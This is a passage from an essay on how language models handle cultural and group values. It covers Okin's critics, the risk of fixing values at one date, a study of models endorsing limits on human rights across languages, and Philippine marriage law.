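Okin's essay drew many replies, several of which appeared with it in a 1999 book. The legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri objected that Okin judged Islam from outside and overlooked Muslim women who argue for equality from religious sources. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh argued that women who defend their traditions may understand their own interests, and that outsiders should not assume they have been indoctrinated. In Fricker's terms, dismissing these women would deny them credibility. Will Kymlicka,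 a defender of minority rights, accepted much of Okin's case. He supports protecting a group from outsiders but not helping it restrict its own members.

The replies correct Okin's picture of women in minority cultures, but they don't remove the problem for developers. When Yao and colleagues had models answer as members of Asian communities, the answers were closer to what people thought their community expected than to what they valued themselves. A developer who trained a model on such answers would strengthen the community's official view against its members. Asking more people helps only if training preserves the minority's answers.

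Kymlicka's distinction is useful when a model helps a user. Suppose a woman asks for help telling her parents that she will not accept the husband they have chosen. A model that urged obedience because her community values it would help the group restrict her. Treating her parents as villains might also serve her badly, since she may want to refuse the marriage and stay close to her family. The model should choose which values to work from based on her request.

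### Values that change

A group's values also change over time, and a model trained on a record of them may hinder that change. Johnson and colleagues warn that developers could "calcify" today's dominant values, and Fraser warns that remedies built around existing identities can prevent historical change. Part of the risk is that models will describe a group's current values inaccurately. Daryani and colleagues found that models' descriptions of countries can be years out of date.

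Such a record can go out of date quickly, as it would have in Ireland. The Irish constitution prohibited divorce until voters narrowly removed the ban in 1995, and in 2015 they approved same-sex marriage by a wide margin. A model trained to express Irish values as of 1990 would have produced arguments for a position that most voters were about to abandon. If people had also relied on it to learn what the Irish believed, dissenters might have felt more alone than they were.

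Books and constitutions also fix values, and constitutions do so deliberately, but a printed constitution shows its date, while a chatbot presents the values as current. When a model reports a group's values, it could meet much of this objection by stating the date of its evidence and how opinion has been changing. This would help less when the model gives advice, because the advice may rest on an outdated assumption without stating it.

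The objection also applies to tests. Johnson argues that evaluation should reveal a model's values rather than prescribe them, and should record distributions, not single verdicts. Otherwise developers may train models towards whatever fixed answer a benchmark rewards. But every test still involves some prescription, because someone has to choose which values to measure.

### When models accept limits on human rights

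Many people who are willing to defer to local values make an exception for human rights. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models give consistent answers about that exception. GPT-4.1 wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right in order to protect something else. For each of 24 articles of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the scenarios covered a mild and a severe restriction, each set in ordinary times, during civil unrest and after a natural disaster. Google Translate produced versions in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Romanian, Russian, Spanish and Zulu, bringing the total to 1,152.

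The researchers gave the scenarios to eleven models from American, Chinese and French companies between June and October 2025. Each model wrote a paragraph on whether the government's action was acceptable, and GPT-4.1 scored the answer from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse).

The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on political and civil rights. But property and freedom of movement, which the study classes as civil and political, were among the rights they were most willing to limit. They were least willing to accept torture. They accepted severe restrictions more often after a natural disaster than during civil unrest. When the models were told to defend government authority, Gemma 3 27B's average rose from 2.27 to almost 5, while Claude Sonnet 4's stayed at 2.4.

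Scores also varied by language, and were generally lowest in English and Spanish and highest in Chinese and Hindi. GPT-3.5 Turbo varied most between languages, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. On a second set of scenarios, based on the European Convention on Human Rights, the average was 2.85 in English and 3.39 in Chinese, and all eleven models scored higher in Chinese. The increase averaged 0.36 for the three models from Chinese companies and 0.61 for the other eight, so the companies' home country does not explain the increase.

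Translation errors may explain some of it. In one printed scenario, a hurricane leaves much of the country "without power", meaning electricity. The Chinese version uses a word for political authority, and a country without authority may seem to need stricter control. Samway and colleagues checked the translations by translating them back into English, but the wrong word could easily have become "power" again, leaving the error unnoticed.

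The study did not measure local opinion, so it does not show that the higher scores in Chinese and Hindi reflect adaptation to it. Its only human comparison was with four computer science students, who rated 20 of the English scenarios. The students' individual averages ranged from 2.10 to 3.60, a wider gap than that between any model and the students' overall average.

The test can also conflict with measures of cultural alignment. One of the mild scenarios introduces three months of compulsory community service for people finishing their education, with a stipend and housing. The study files it under freedom from slavery. A severe one allows security forces to detain people without charge. Suppose that the public in some country is fairly willing to accept both, and that two models answer as follows:

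| | Local average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory community service | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Detention without charge | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Average endorsement | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Average distance from local opinion | | 0 | 2 |

Model A matches local opinion perfectly but scores two points higher than Model B on endorsing limits to rights. A developer who used the World Values Survey as the standard would choose A, while one who wanted low endorsement scores would choose B. The two aims don't always conflict, because in a country whose people reject both policies, following local opinion would lower a model's endorsement score.

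A universalist doesn't have to want a score of 1 on every scenario either. The Universal Declaration allows legal limits on rights to protect other people's rights, public order and the general welfare. Someone could believe firmly in human rights and still accept compulsory community service. The scores also measure only endorsement, not how accurately a model reports local opinion.

### Marriage in the Philippine constitution

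The 1987 Philippine constitution calls marriage "an inviolable social institution" and the foundation of the family, and requires the state to protect it. An accurate account would include this idea of permanence, but would also explain that the restrictions on divorce come from ordinary legislation, which has long made an exception for Muslims, and that Filipinos disagree about them. In 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to legalise divorce.

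GPT-3 reportedly summarised this provision as a statement about heterosexual marriage. Such a summary is a mistake on every view discussed here. A relativist needs to know what the society's norm is. A universalist has to describe the provision correctly before criticising it, and a pluralist can't weigh permanence against freedom if the summary omits permanence. A Filipino campaigner for divorce also needs to know exactly what the constitution says. Whether the mistake wrongs Filipinos is a separate question. Fraser, for example, would ask whether an institution had relied on the summary in a way that affected anyone's standing.

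How a model can best serve a user depends on her situation and beliefs. Suppose a Catholic woman in Quezon City asks how to get away from a violent husband. Advice to get a divorce could be useless under Philippine law, and a lecture on the sanctity of marriage could put her in danger. A good answer would start with her safety and explain protection orders, then distinguish annulment from legal separation, which lets spouses live apart but not remarry. If she believes that marriage is for life, separation may suit her, and the model can help her without sharing or disputing that belief.

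People disagree most about whether a model should endorse a group's values. Suppose a user asks whether marriage should be permanent, and the model sets out the arguments but declines to choose. A relativist who thinks the Philippine constitution settles what is right for Filipinos would say the model has failed to affirm a truth about the Philippines. A Catholic who believes marriage is permanent for everyone would also object. Someone who believes in a universal right to leave a marriage would say the model should have rejected the constitution's provision. Human rights law only partly supports this last view. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights grants men and women equal rights when a marriage is dissolved, but it doesn't require countries to allow divorce. In 1986 the European Court of Human Rights found no right to divorce in the European Convention.

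A pluralist can accept the model's refusal to choose, since lifelong commitment and the freedom to leave are both genuine values. Taylor's argument also permits it, because respecting a tradition doesn't require judging it favourably. The refusal would be harder to defend if the same model readily told Spanish users that their liberal divorce law was right. The model would then be treating a liberal position as common sense and a Catholic one as too controversial to endorse.
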